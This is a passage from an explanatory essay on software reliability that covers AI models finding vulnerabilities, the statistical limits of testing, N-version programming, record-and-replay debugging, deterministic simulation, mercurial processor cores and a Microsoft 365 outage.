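*N* ≈ 121 + (2/3) × 250 ≈ 288

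The corrected formula follows from a simple model. Suppose there are *N* issues, and each AI model independently has the same chance *p* of finding any one of them. The expected numbers of issues that nobody finds (*f*₀), that one model finds, and that two models find are:

- *f*₀ = *N*(1 − *p*)³
- *f*₁ = 3*Np*(1 − *p*)²
- *f*₂ = 3*Np*²(1 − *p*)

*f*₁² / (3*f*₂) equals *N*(1 − *p*)³, the number of issues that nobody found, so we can calculate that number without knowing *p*. With Echo's figures, it is 100² / 60, or about 167. Adding the 121 known issues gives an estimated total of 288.

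Under these assumptions, each model found about one issue in six. The formula also predicts that all three models would agree on 1.3 issues, close to the actual 1. At that rate, it would take about 25 independent readers to together miss only 1% of the issues, whereas five would be enough if each caught 60%.

The estimate is rough, and errors in its assumptions could make it too high or too low. Some issues are surely harder to find than others, and the models will tend to find the same easy ones, which lowers the estimate. The calculation also leaves out any issue that none of the models could ever notice, so 288 could be far too low.

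But models may also agree less than chance would predict, because each notices different things, and this makes the estimate too high. If one model searched only the first half of a program and another only the second half, they would have no finds in common even if together they had found every bug. *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026) gives an example from Echo's test. Mythos found a flaw in the JavaScript package that the other two models missed. GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code, and GPT-5.6 Sol looked at it while hunting for a different type of attack.

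False alarms push it up as well, since different models are unlikely to make the same mistake. Echo tried to exploit the 55 issues that the models had rated high or critical, and 13 of them, about 24%, didn't work at all. If 24 of the 100 single finds were also false and all the shared ones were real, the estimate would fall to:

97 + 76² / 60 ≈ 193

Other features of the study add to the uncertainty. Echo pooled results from three projects, although no model did best in all three. Each model searched each project only once, so a second run of the same model might also have found different issues. GLM-5.3, one of the models tested, wrote the attacks that Echo used to check all the models' findings. Echo also sells a service that runs several models, as its press release shows (*Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities*, IT Business Net, 2026), so it benefits commercially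 if models find different issues.

Still, Echo isn't alone in finding little overlap. *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (Markovic, 2026) reports a similar result for commercial security tools. The German security firm SRLabs found that even a small model running on a laptop caught some issues that larger models had missed. A good many issues probably remain in those three projects beyond the 121, though 288 is not a reliable total.

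### Why earlier readers missed these defects

The evidence suggests that many of the old defects were within human understanding, so better readers were not the only way to find them. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities, isolated the code behind Anthropic's best-known examples and gave it to small, cheap models. The models recovered much of Mythos Preview's analysis.

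Results on the OpenBSD defect were more mixed, according to the news site The Decoder. One freely available model worked out the whole problem in a single run and proposed essentially the same fix that OpenBSD had adopted. Another classified the code as "robust to such scenarios". In separate tests by the company Vidoc, Claude Opus 4.6 found the defect in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time.

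AISLE's test made the job much easier by supplying the right lines of code, since picking them out of a whole operating system is a large part of the work. The result still shows that a fairly modest AI reader could often recognise a defect once pointed to the right place. Finding that place had long depended on human experts, who Mozilla says are scarce and work slowly. AI had begun to help before Mythos Preview appeared, since AISLE had already spent about a year building and running its own system.

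AI made it possible to buy this kind of attention in bulk. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000, not counting the cost of building the model. The run that found the 27-year-old defect cost under $50, though nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. The search also produced several dozen other findings. Anyone could have read the same code since 1998, but much of what had been missing was skilled attention.

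## Why testing cannot rule out rare failures

Engineers also look for defects by running a program and checking its answers. Tests catch many mistakes that people miss when reading the code, but automated tests ran the faulty line in FFmpeg about five million times without exposing the defect. How much engineers can infer from a test about inputs they did not try depends on the kind of system.

### Continuous and discrete systems

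A spring scale that reads correctly at one kilogram and at two will be close to correct at one and a half. In a continuous system like this, small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output, so each test also gives information about nearby inputs. Parnas explained in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985) that such systems contain "no hidden surprises" as long as every component stays within its normal operating range. He wrote this when he resigned from a panel advising on missile-defence software, which he thought nobody could ever trust.

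Because software is discrete, a small change in input can make its output jump. In the binary search program, if `low + high` equals 2,147,483,647, the computed midpoint is 1,073,741,823. If either marker is one higher, the midpoint becomes −1,073,741,824. A tester could try a million smaller sums without seeing any sign of this failure.

Engineers built discrete systems before computers existed, but these had few enough states to test every one. Computer chips have far too many states for that. Parnas pointed out that chips mostly consist of many copies of a few small circuits, each of which engineers can test completely. Programmers seldom have a reason to write such repetitive software, so they can't test it the same way.

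Even a very small program can have too many possible inputs to test them all. Suppose a function takes two 64-bit numbers. Each number has 2^64 possible values, so there are 2^128 possible pairs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A computer that checked a billion pairs a second would need about 10^22 years, nearly 800 billion times the age of the universe. If the function also kept state between runs, testers would have to consider sequences of inputs as well.

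Most programs treat large groups of inputs alike, so testers who can read the code can aim tests at the boundaries between groups, such as the largest sum that fits in 32 bits. Parnas similarly recommended building software from small modules, because each has only a few cases to analyse. But he warned that people cannot keep track of all the conditions that arise when the many modules of a large system interact.

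### What a run without failures shows

Testers who cannot try every input can still estimate how often a program fails. Suppose the program fails on a fraction *p* of the inputs it receives in use, and testers pick inputs at random from these. The program passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*.

After *n* passes, the testers can work out how high *p* would have to be for such a run to be unlikely. If "unlikely" means a 5% chance, they solve:

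(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

When *p* is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is very close to −*p*. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, which gives:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

After 3,000 tests without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the program fails on at most one input in 1,000. If it failed more often, 3,000 tests would have exposed at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For 99% confidence in the same limit, they need about 4,600 tests without a failure.

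The same calculation works for hours of operation. Showing with 99% confidence that a failure rate is below 10^−*x* per hour takes 4.6 × 10^*x* hours without a failure (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015, *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*). For a rate of 10^−9 per hour, that is 4.6 billion hours, or about 525,000 years.

Engineers set targets of this size for systems such as aircraft controls. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing ten copies at once would cut the expected wait for a failure to about 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 would cut it to about 114 years.

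Computing has become much cheaper since then. A million simulated copies running at normal speed could complete 4.6 billion hours in a little over six months. But they would need 4.6 billion hours of realistic and varied input, including rare events that the simulation's designers might never have thought of. Every answer would also need checking, which Butler and Finelli noted often takes longer than running the program. They also found that systems that seldom receive input are easier to test. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time for their target falls to 1.3 years.

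Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini approached the problem differently in 1993. They asked how long a system that has already run for *T* hours without failing is likely to continue. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, give their formula. If every failure rate seemed equally likely at the start, the chance of running for another *t* hours without failure is:

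*T* / (*T* + *t*)

A system that has run for ten years without failure has an even chance of running another ten without failure. For the risk of failure in the next hour to be as low as one in a billion, the system would need to have run without failure for about a billion hours.

Other evidence can improve these odds considerably. Suppose engineers have good reason to be 90% sure a small program contains no defects. Its chance of running without failure is then at least 90% over any period, however long. Bishop and Bloomfield compare this with the 1% chance that Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives for a period 100 times as long as the testing. But the 90% is hard to justify. Ladkin and Littlewood write that assessors usually need to know how the software works inside as well as how it has performed, but that inside knowledge is also "rarely if ever sufficient" by itself.

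### Why tests must resemble actual use

The 3/*n* rule holds only if the tests are a fair sample of the inputs the program will receive in use. Suppose one request in 1,000 is of an unusual type on which a program always fails. Testers who run 10,000 ordinary requests will see no failures and calculate an upper limit of 0.0003, although the true failure rate is 0.001. Running more ordinary requests would lower the calculated limit and move it further from the true rate. Bishop and Povyakalo, in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, recommend testing each type of request in proportion to how often it occurs in use.

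Past operation may not show that software will be reliable for a new customer, even if the new mix of inputs nearly matches the old one. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software with a maintenance mode, which technicians enter through a special combination of inputs and in which the software stops doing its normal job. The operating records would probably leave out maintenance sessions because they seem irrelevant, and a new customer may not know the mode exists. If the customer's equipment occasionally produces the special combination, the software will fail, even though every other input matches the records. Ladkin and Littlewood therefore insist that the new mix of inputs be identical to the earlier one.

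They also describe a program whose developers had avoided any dependence on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer anyway, and the program soon stopped working properly. Nobody had thought of the jammer's signal as an input, so years of normal operation would not have shown what happened when GPS failed.

Attackers make the problem worse because they choose their inputs. If FFmpeg's five million test runs had been a random sample, the rule would put the line's failure rate below about one in 1.7 million. That bound may well hold for ordinary videos, but an attacker can make a picture with enough slices to trigger the defect every time.

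### Defects that hardly ever cause failures

Many defects cause failures so rarely that testers are unlikely to see them. In 1984, Edward Adams of IBM studied records of problems that customers had with the company's software. *Software metrics* (Fenton and Neil, 1999) reports his finding that a small proportion of the hidden defects caused most of the failures. Adams concluded that fixing defects in advance helped mainly by removing a few troublesome ones found early in a program's life. For most defects found after long use, a typical customer did better to wait for a problem than to install every fix, partly because the fixes could introduce new mistakes.

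Some defects are much rarer than others partly because of how programs are structured. A program constantly chooses between alternatives, and a line of code runs only if every choice leading to it goes the right way. A line behind 20 choices with even odds runs about one time in a million. Bishop and Bloomfield (2003), in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, argue that multiplying many such probabilities should give failure rates a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. They checked this against 28 known defects in a program of about 10,000 lines written for the European Space Agency, and the failure rates roughly fitted the prediction.

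An earlier analysis had found that the log-normal curve fitted Adams's data well, with σ, the width of the bell curve, between about 2.6 and 3.5 for IBM's software. If σ is 3, the most active 1% of defects cause about three-quarters of all failures, while the least active half cause only about one failure in 700.

A defect that rarely causes failures on one computer can still cause frequent failures across many. If it causes a failure once in 1,000 years on a single machine, a million machines will have about 1,000 failures a year.

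The number of defects that testers find is also a poor guide to how many remain. Fenton and Neil describe a study of two releases of a large commercial system, in which nearly all the defects found before release were in modules that caused almost no problems in use. They suspect that testers had tested those modules more thoroughly, but the study had no records of testing effort to confirm this.

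### A limit on the remaining failure rate

Testers can nevertheless put a limit on how bad things are without knowing how often each defect causes failures. Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction*, showed that if a program starts with *N* defects, and people fix each one as soon as it causes a failure, then after *t* hours of use the expected failure rate is at most:

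*N* / (*e* × *t*)

Here *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718. The proof considers one defect at a time:

1. A defect that causes failures at a rate of λ per hour has a probability of e^(−λ*t*) of causing none in *t* hours, and so of remaining in the program.
2. If it remains, it adds λ to the program's failure rate. If developers have fixed it, it adds nothing. Its expected contribution is therefore λ × e^(−λ*t*).
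3. This is small when λ is high, because the defect has almost certainly gone. It is also small when λ is low, because the defect rarely matters.
4. The contribution is greatest when λ = 1/*t*, where the slope of the curve, (1 − λ*t*) × e^(−λ*t*), is zero. Its value there is 1/(*e* × *t*).
5. None of the *N* defects can contribute more than this, so together they contribute at most *N*/(*e* × *t*).

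For a program with 100 defects and 10,000 hours of use, the limit is 100 / (2.718 × 10,000), or 0.0037 failures per hour, which is one failure every 272 hours. The table shows the case where all 100 defects have the same failure rate.

| How often each defect causes a failure | Chance that it remains after 10,000 hours | Expected failures per hour from all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 hours | 0.005% | 0.0000045 |
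| Once in 10,000 hours | 37% | 0.0037 |
| Once in 100,000 hours | 90% | 0.0009 |
| Once in 1,000,000 hours | 99% | 0.0001 |

As with Anderson's *K*/*t*, doubling the hours only halves the limit on the failure rate. Reaching 10^−9 failures per hour could take up to 368 million hours, or 42,000 years, for each defect the program started with. If the defects' failure rates follow a log-normal distribution with σ = 3, the limit falls to a little over a third of its value. In the example, it drops from 0.0037 to 0.0013 failures per hour, which still allows a failure about every 750 hours.

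The result assumes that people use the program in the same way throughout, that fixing one defect does not affect the others, and that no two defects cause a failure on the same input. It also assumes that somebody notices every failure and fixes its cause at once. Bishop and Bloomfield show that if developers fix a defect only after *d* failures, the limit is *d* times higher. If they wait for the eighth report, as Anderson said IBM did, the limit in the example is 0.029 failures per hour, or one every 34 hours. Engineers also have to estimate *N*, often from the number of lines of code.

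Butler and Finelli examined whether engineers could instead predict reliability from how quickly debugging improves a program. In an earlier experiment, testers removed six bugs from a program one at a time, and its failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first removal to 0.077% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended this trend to their one-in-a-billion target for a ten-hour mission, assuming that the program handled ten inputs a second. The testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

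### Can separately written versions cover for each other?

Since the late 1970s, some engineers have tried to get around these limits by having separate teams write the same program. In this method, called N-version programming, a computer runs all the versions at once and accepts the majority answer. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Testers could then measure each version's failure rate directly and calculate how often they would fail together.

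Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked students at two American universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately but used the same specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct. Each of the 27 finished programs had to pass 200 random tests. By the 3/*n* rule, passing these tests shows only that a program fails on less than 1.5% of inputs.

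Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference version. Six programs never failed. The worst failed 9,656 times, and the average was 702 failures per program. At least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 127 expected if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

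The student programmers had often made the same mistakes. Some checked whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. If they do, the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, depending on which point is in the middle, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round their results. Knight and Leveson found that about half of the defects involved two or more programs. In questionnaires, the students had also named surprisingly similar parts of the task as the hardest.

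Butler and Finelli add that testing also cannot give engineers confidence that two versions of a program fail independently. If the versions failed together once in ten million hours, a thousand times more often than they would if their failures were independent, a hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failures.

Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. The original paper said that the programs were small, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and that Knight and Leveson did not know whether the result would extend to others. It also said the result did not mean that N-version programming never works.

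In fact, their published counts show that voting would have helped a good deal. They make it possible to calculate how often at least two of three programs would fail together, averaged over all 2,925 ways of choosing three from the 27:

| System | Failures per million tests |
|---|---|
| One program, on average | 702 |
| Three programs with voting, on average | 37 |
| Three programs with voting, if failures were independent | about 1 |

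Voting makes the average system about 19 times more reliable, compared with about 640 times if the failures were independent. The true benefit may be somewhat greater, because two programs that fail on the same test may give different wrong answers, and the computer would at least detect the disagreement.

A single well-written program can be more reliable than a group of three. For the six programs that never failed, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of three failures per million tests, far below the average for groups of three. But the 200 acceptance tests could not have identified these six, because a program with the average failure rate had an 87% chance of passing them all, and even the worst program had about a one-in-seven chance.

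Two versions can also be useful without a vote if the system has a safe way to respond when they disagree. Knight and Leveson mention railway signals in Sweden that turn red, and an Airbus wing-flap control system that disconnects and leaves the crew to use backup procedures. These systems can still fail if both programs make the same mistake at the same time.

Cost used to be a major obstacle to N-version programming, since writing three programs costs about three times as much as writing one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made programs much cheaper to produce and people have begun generating many versions from one specification. Developers who want to rely on a vote between the versions still have to find out how often they make the same mistakes.

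## What replay explains and what it leaves unexplored

When a program fails, engineers want to make it fail again so they can examine what happened. The binary search bug was easy to repeat because the same list crashed the program every time. Other failures happen only on some runs, even though the code and data seem the same, because the program also depends on conditions that nobody recorded.

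### Hidden inputs

Large programs usually run several threads, which are sequences of instructions that take turns on one processor core or run at the same time on several. The operating system decides when each thread runs, depending on what else the computer is doing. Programs also read the clock and wait for network messages, which can arrive in a different order each time. The thread schedule, the clock readings, and the messages and their order are all inputs to the program.

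A bug in SQLite, a very widely used database program, shows how much can depend on timing. SQLite first writes changed pages to a log and later copies them into the main database file, an operation called a checkpoint. It keeps track of the log's length and of how many logged pages it has copied. Once it has copied them all, the next write starts the log again from the beginning. Manino and Carretero (2026), in *Hunting a 16-year-old SQLite bug with TLA+*, reproduce the code, in which writes and checkpoints use separate locks and so can overlap. With invented numbers, the failure can happen like this:

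1. The log contains ten pages, and SQLite has copied all ten.
2. One thread begins a checkpoint and reads the log's length, which is ten.
3. Before it continues, another thread writes a page and restarts the log. The length is now one, and the number of copied pages is zero.
4. The first thread compares the old length with the new number of copied pages and finds ten pages to copy. When it finishes, it sets the number of copied pages to ten.
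5. Later writes fill pages two to ten of the log. SQLite treats them as already copied, so they never reach the database file.

This is a race condition, a defect whose effects depend on which thread reaches a certain point first. It corrupted databases at the networking company Tailscale 19 times in six months, according to the company's *How we tracked down a 16-year-old SQLite bug* (2026). The incidents were sometimes hours apart and sometimes weeks. Tailscale's engineers reread their own code, found nothing the incidents had in common, and could not reproduce the failure.

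Tailscale tried a form of replay. Its engineers began logging every statement that changed a database so they could rebuild a damaged one from a backup. This worked because the log contained the statements but not the timing that had caused the damage. In two incidents, however, the statements did not replay cleanly, and the engineers found that data saved by one transaction had been invisible to later ones. SQLite's developers then wrote a tool to record what happened during checkpoints. After the next corruption, they used its logs to find the race, which they estimate had been in SQLite for at least 16 years.

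A Heisenbug, named after Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, is a failure that vanishes when someone looks for it. Attaching a debugger or adding a line of logging can hide the failure because it changes the program's timing. *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985) contrasts Heisenbugs with "Bohrbugs", which fail every time and are easy to catch.

Jim Gray worked at Tandem, which made computers designed to keep running when parts failed. He suspected that most defects left in well-tested software were Heisenbugs, caused by races, full storage or odd hardware conditions. To check, he looked at the error logs of one program on several dozen systems. When a process detected a fault, it stopped, and a partner process retried the operation. The retry also failed for only one of 132 software faults. The sample is narrow, but it helps explain why Tandem's systems seldom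 went down even though Gray estimated that they contained thousands of bugs. Retrying worked because conditions had changed slightly. An exact replay would have reproduced the failure, which a developer needs in order to find the cause.

### Recording a run with rr

The debugger rr records a program while it runs on Linux and can then repeat that run exactly. O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability*, explain how they built it, mostly at Mozilla, to debug Firefox. They rely on the fact that processors are almost entirely deterministic, so rr has to save only what comes from outside the program and the few things inside it that can vary:

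- **Results from the operating system.** When a program reads a file, receives a message or asks for the time, rr saves the answer.
- **Switches between threads.** rr lets only one thread run at a time and records when it changes to another.
- **Unpredictable instructions.** A few processor instructions, such as one that reads a built-in time counter, can give different results each time. rr saves these results or prevents the program from using the instruction.

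Thread switches are the hardest to reproduce, because rr has to interrupt the program at exactly the same point. Processors don't count instructions consistently enough to locate that point. For example, a processor counts an instruction twice if it has to start again because its data was not yet in memory. O'Callahan and colleagues found one reliable counter on Intel processors, which counts completed conditional branches, the points where a program chooses between two paths. rr combines this count with the contents of the processor's registers, its small internal stores, to identify the right instruction.

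During replay, rr reruns the program's own instructions but not the program's requests to the operating system. If the program originally read a file, rr skips the request and puts the saved data into memory. Every value in the program's memory is the same as before and in the same location.

Developers can also use rr to work backwards from a failure. The rr website gives an example from Firefox's page layout code, where a developer finds a width of 12,000 and knows it is wrong. The developer tells the debugger to watch the memory that holds the width and run in reverse. It stops at the line `mRect = aRect`, where the width changed from 11,220 to 12,000. The developer can then trace where `aRect` came from in the same way.

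rr saves copies of the program's state as it runs. To go backwards, it restores an earlier copy and runs forwards to the point the developer wants. Making a copy usually takes less than ten milliseconds.

Recording slows programs down, by an amount that depends heavily on how much work they do in parallel. O'Callahan and colleagues measured these running times on a laptop with four cores:

| Task | Recording, compared with a normal run | Replay, compared with a normal run |
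|---|---|---|
| Copying 15,200 files | 1.49× | 0.72× |
| Firefox tests of web forms | 1.49× | 1.01× |
| Network test of Samba, a file-sharing program | 1.57× | 1.23× |
| JavaScript speed test | 1.79× | 1.56× |
| Building a program with eight parallel jobs | 7.85× | 11.93× |

Replay can be faster than the original run because rr skips work such as reading files. The parallel build was slow largely because rr kept it on one core, which alone more than tripled the build time. O'Callahan (2014) described this restriction as inherent to rr's design, since recording several cores with low overhead would need new hardware.

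Using one core also hides some bugs. On a multicore processor, one core's changes to memory can reach the others out of order. Failures caused by this reordering never happen under rr. *OmniLink* (2026) describes a tool for checking concurrent programs, which do several things at once, against a specification. Its developers used rr to replay randomised tests, and rr worked on every system they evaluated, except that it couldn't reproduce these memory effects. rr also disables direct access to graphics processors, which run most large neural networks, because it can't record what they write to shared memory.

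For the bugs it can capture, rr makes the cause much easier to find. But somebody has to be recording when the failure happens, and has to recognise that something went wrong. The developer in the Firefox example already knew that 12,000 was the wrong width.

### How many orders are possible?

A recording preserves one order in which the threads' steps took place, out of a very large number of possible orders. Suppose two threads each take ten steps. Each thread's own steps stay in sequence, so choosing which ten of the 20 positions belong to the first thread fixes the whole order. The number of possible choices is:

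20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756

The number grows very quickly with more steps or more threads:

| Threads | Steps in each | Possible orders | Time to try them all at a million a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 184,756 | 0.2 seconds |
| 2 | 20 | 137,846,528,820 | 38 hours |
| 3 | 10 | 5,550,996,791,340 | 64 days |
| 2 | 50 | about 10^29 | about 3 × 10^15 years |

Replaying a successful run produces the same success every time. It does not test the other orders in which the program's operations could run, including any that would make the program fail.

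Testers seldom need to try every order. Many orders give the same result because the threads work on different data, and a race may depend on the order of only a few steps. Suppose a program with two ten-step threads fails whenever the second thread's fifth step falls between the first thread's fifth and sixth. This happens in 31,752 of the 184,756 possible orders, or about 17%. If testers picked orders at random, with each equally likely, they would probably see the failure within a few runs.

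Ordinary runs don't sample the possible thread orders evenly. If the dangerous gap lasts a few billionths of a second, the other thread may almost never reach the critical step during it. O'Callahan and colleagues therefore added a "chaos mode" to rr that makes switches between threads more random. They report that it lets them reproduce many more bugs.

### Simulating a whole system from one number

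Deterministic simulation testing combines exact replay with a search through many different runs. Developers use it mainly for distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate by exchanging messages. The system's real code runs inside a simulator that controls its clocks, network, disks and random choices.

All the variation between runs comes from a single number called a seed. A formula turns the seed into a long sequence of numbers that look random but are always the same for that seed. The simulator uses them to set how long each message takes, when a machine crashes, and which data on a disk gets damaged. TigerBeetle's *Deterministic Simulation Testing* explains that developers can repeat a failed run from its seed if they use the same version of the code. They don't need a recording of the network or the disks, because the simulator regenerates everything.

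The developers of the database FoundationDB run tens of thousands of these simulations every night. FoundationDB's *Simulation and Testing* describes one of their most effective faults, called "swizzle-clogging". The simulator picks some machines at random, blocks their network connections one by one, then unblocks them in a different random order. This tends to expose problems that would be extremely rare in real use.

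The simulator also needs a way to recognise a wrong result. In one FoundationDB test, the stored entries form a ring, and many transactions rearrange it at once. Each transaction on its own would leave the ring intact, so testers can tell that two have interfered if the ring is broken, without working out the correct final arrangement in advance.

FoundationDB's developers estimate that they have run the equivalent of about a trillion processor-hours of simulation. This total indicates how hard they have searched for bugs, but it can't be converted into a failure rate. It is more than 200 times the 4.6 billion hours needed to show, with 99% confidence, a failure rate below one in a billion per hour, but that calculation requires failure-free hours that resemble actual use. The developers used the simulations to find and fix bugs, the simulated faults are deliberately severe, and the estimate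 is adjusted upward for that severity.

TigerBeetle, a database for financial transactions, keeps copies of its data on several machines, called replicas. According to TigerBeetle's *Protocol-Aware Deterministic Simulation Testing* (2026), its simulator checks each replica's internal state as well as the answers that users receive. Some checks look for events that must never happen, such as two replicas recording different requests at the same place in their logs, while others confirm that required events eventually happen, such as a replica recovering a lost block of data when another still has a good copy. Users might not notice a failed recovery, because the remaining replicas could still answer.

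FoundationDB and TigerBeetle were written with simulation in mind. The company Antithesis sells a system for testing software that wasn't, which runs the whole program inside a deterministic virtual machine. Like rr, it keeps each run on a single processor core, but it carries out many runs in parallel.

### What simulation has found

Antithesis has found some bugs that were almost impossible to catch otherwise. *Jesse's Notes from the Antithesis BugBash Conference* describes how Jesse evaluated it for the database company MongoDB in 2020. One bug had appeared once in tens of thousands of hours of stress testing, and Antithesis found it reliably in about 24 hours.

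In 2025 the developers of etcd, a database that the widely used Kubernetes software depends on, reported on 830 hours of testing with Antithesis, which simulated 4.5 years of use. The tests found every known bug the developers had included as a check, along with several new ones. One serious bug was in all of etcd's stable releases, and the existing tests had missed it. The work also exposed a mistake in the model the developers used to judge whether etcd's answers were correct. Until they fixed that mistake, their tests could have misjudged a run no matter how often they repeated it.

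Finding the SQLite race was another success, though an easier one than it first appears. SQLite's developers had seen the race happen only after adding special code to trigger it. In 2026, after they had released a repair, an Antithesis employee asked Anthropic's model Claude to set up a test of the faulty version, with writes and checkpoints running at the same time. The test used general checks, such as whether any saved data had disappeared, and it found the bug in 15 minutes. The repaired version passed the same test. The employee already knew that the bug existed and which part of SQLite contained it, so there were far fewer places to search than there would be for unknown bugs. Antithesis was also promoting its own product.

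### What TigerBeetle's simulator missed

TigerBeetle paid Kyle Kingsbury, who tests distributed databases under the name Jepsen, to examine its software. *TigerBeetle 0.16.11* (Kingsbury, 2025) reported seven crashes and two cases of incorrect results, one of them minor. In the other, which was serious, searches with more than one condition often left out some or all of the matching records, even on healthy systems. Four of TigerBeetle's automated testing programs, including the simulator, had missed this bug.

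To answer such a search, TigerBeetle goes through a list of records for each condition and finds those that appear in both. Suppose transfers 2, 5 and 9 meet the first condition, and transfers 1, 5, 7 and 9 meet the second. When one list reaches 5, the other can skip straight to 5. The bug was in the code for skipping, which sometimes treated a list as finished too early.

Two of the four testing programs never combined lists. The other two did, but TigerBeetle's *Fuzzer Blind Spots (Meet Jepsen!)* (2025) explains that they set the searches in advance and created each transfer to match exactly one. The matching records were next to each other in every list, so the database never had to skip. The developers chose this design so they could check the number of results without writing a complete model of the database. No seed could produce data that would make the database skip, so running more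 seeds would not have helped.

Kingsbury had written a complete model in more than 1,600 lines of code and compared its answers with TigerBeetle's. After TigerBeetle's developers switched to random records and a detailed model of their own, their tests reproduced the bug easily.

The simulator missed another bug because it damaged disks too severely. It corrupted whole sections, which TigerBeetle detected with a checksum (a number calculated from the data) and then repaired. Kingsbury changed single bits instead, some of them in unused space that the checksum didn't cover. The data passed the check, but TigerBeetle then crashed because the unused space wasn't all zeros. Three more crashes involved upgrades between versions, which TigerBeetle's tests hardly covered.

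Kingsbury still judged TigerBeetle favourably overall. He found "exceptional resilience to disk corruption", and from version 0.16.26 on, the results matched TigerBeetle's promise that transactions behave as if they happened one at a time, in order. Its developers argue that external tests can't detect many of the internal problems their simulator checks for. That is reasonable, but it took an outsider with a separate model to find the missing search results.

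### Processors that silently miscompute

rr and these simulators all assume that the processor carries out its instructions correctly. A few processors don't. Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Cores that don't count*, described "mercurial" cores at Google that occasionally produce wrong results and otherwise seem to work normally. They had passed the manufacturer's tests, and nothing signals an error when they go wrong. Google found a few per several thousand machines, so a company with 100,000 machines might have dozens. Facebook saw a similar rate, and Alibaba's cloud business has since reported such errors too.

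A mercurial core can make a correct program look defective. If engineers rerun the program on another machine, it will probably give the right answer, so they may spend a long time looking for a race condition that doesn't exist. A small change to the program can also make the errors appear or disappear, because it changes which instructions the core executes.

These cores break a rule that Gray's method relied on, that a part should either work correctly or stop. One defence is to have several machines do the same calculation and compare the results. TigerBeetle's replicas already do something similar in live use. One of them, the primary, puts all requests in order, and any other replica whose stored data no longer matches the primary's shuts itself down. If the mercurial core were in the primary, though, the healthy replicas would shut down instead.

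## Failures caused by interactions between working parts

Most of the failures described so far began with a mistake in one program. Large online services run many programs on thousands of machines, and they can also fail because of how those parts affect one another. The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026 involved an ordinary defect that did little harm until several routine conditions coincided.

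### The Microsoft 365 outage

Microsoft 365's workplace services include Exchange Online, for email, and Teams, for chat and video meetings. Connections to Exchange Online pass through a group of servers called the networking gateway. In July 2026 Microsoft installed a Windows fix written just for these servers. It ran without trouble for more than three months, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), which reprints Microsoft's preliminary report.

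The fix contained a locking defect. A lock lets only one thread at a time use a piece of shared data while the others wait. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that threads competing for a lock used up the servers' processor time and memory. The problem was worse on newer machines with more cores.

A bigger machine can end up overloaded when a smaller one doesn't. Suppose, for illustration, that each request takes ten milliseconds of work and holds the lock for one of them. The lock then limits any machine to 1,000 requests a second. A machine with eight cores can handle only 800 a second, so it never reaches that limit. A machine with 64 cores ought to handle 6,400. If the system therefore sends it 2,000 a second, the queue grows by 1,000 requests every second, and each takes up memory while it waits.

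Microsoft's load tests used less powerful machines with fewer cores. The company usually concentrates on older and weaker machines to find out whether an update will overload them, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026). That makes sense for most defects, but this one did the most damage on the most powerful machines.

Just after 8 p.m. New York time on 11 November, an automatic system moved Teams traffic onto the gateway that Exchange Online uses. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was already out of service. The preliminary report attributed this to an unrelated problem the day before, but Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the final version, attributed it to planned maintenance. Each remaining server therefore had to take 1/0.86, or about 1.16 times, its usual share. If Teams added a fifth to the total traffic (another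 invented figure), each server's load would rise to 1.2 × 1.16, or about 1.4 times normal.

Scattered servers failed over the next 15 hours, but Microsoft had little idea that a larger problem was developing. Then traffic peaked during the American working day. When a server stopped responding, the system automatically sent its traffic to healthy ones, which became busier and hit the same defect. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. If the remaining fifth had received all the traffic, each would have had five times its normal load. Barriers that should have kept the failure within one region didn't work, and the preliminary report didn't explain why.

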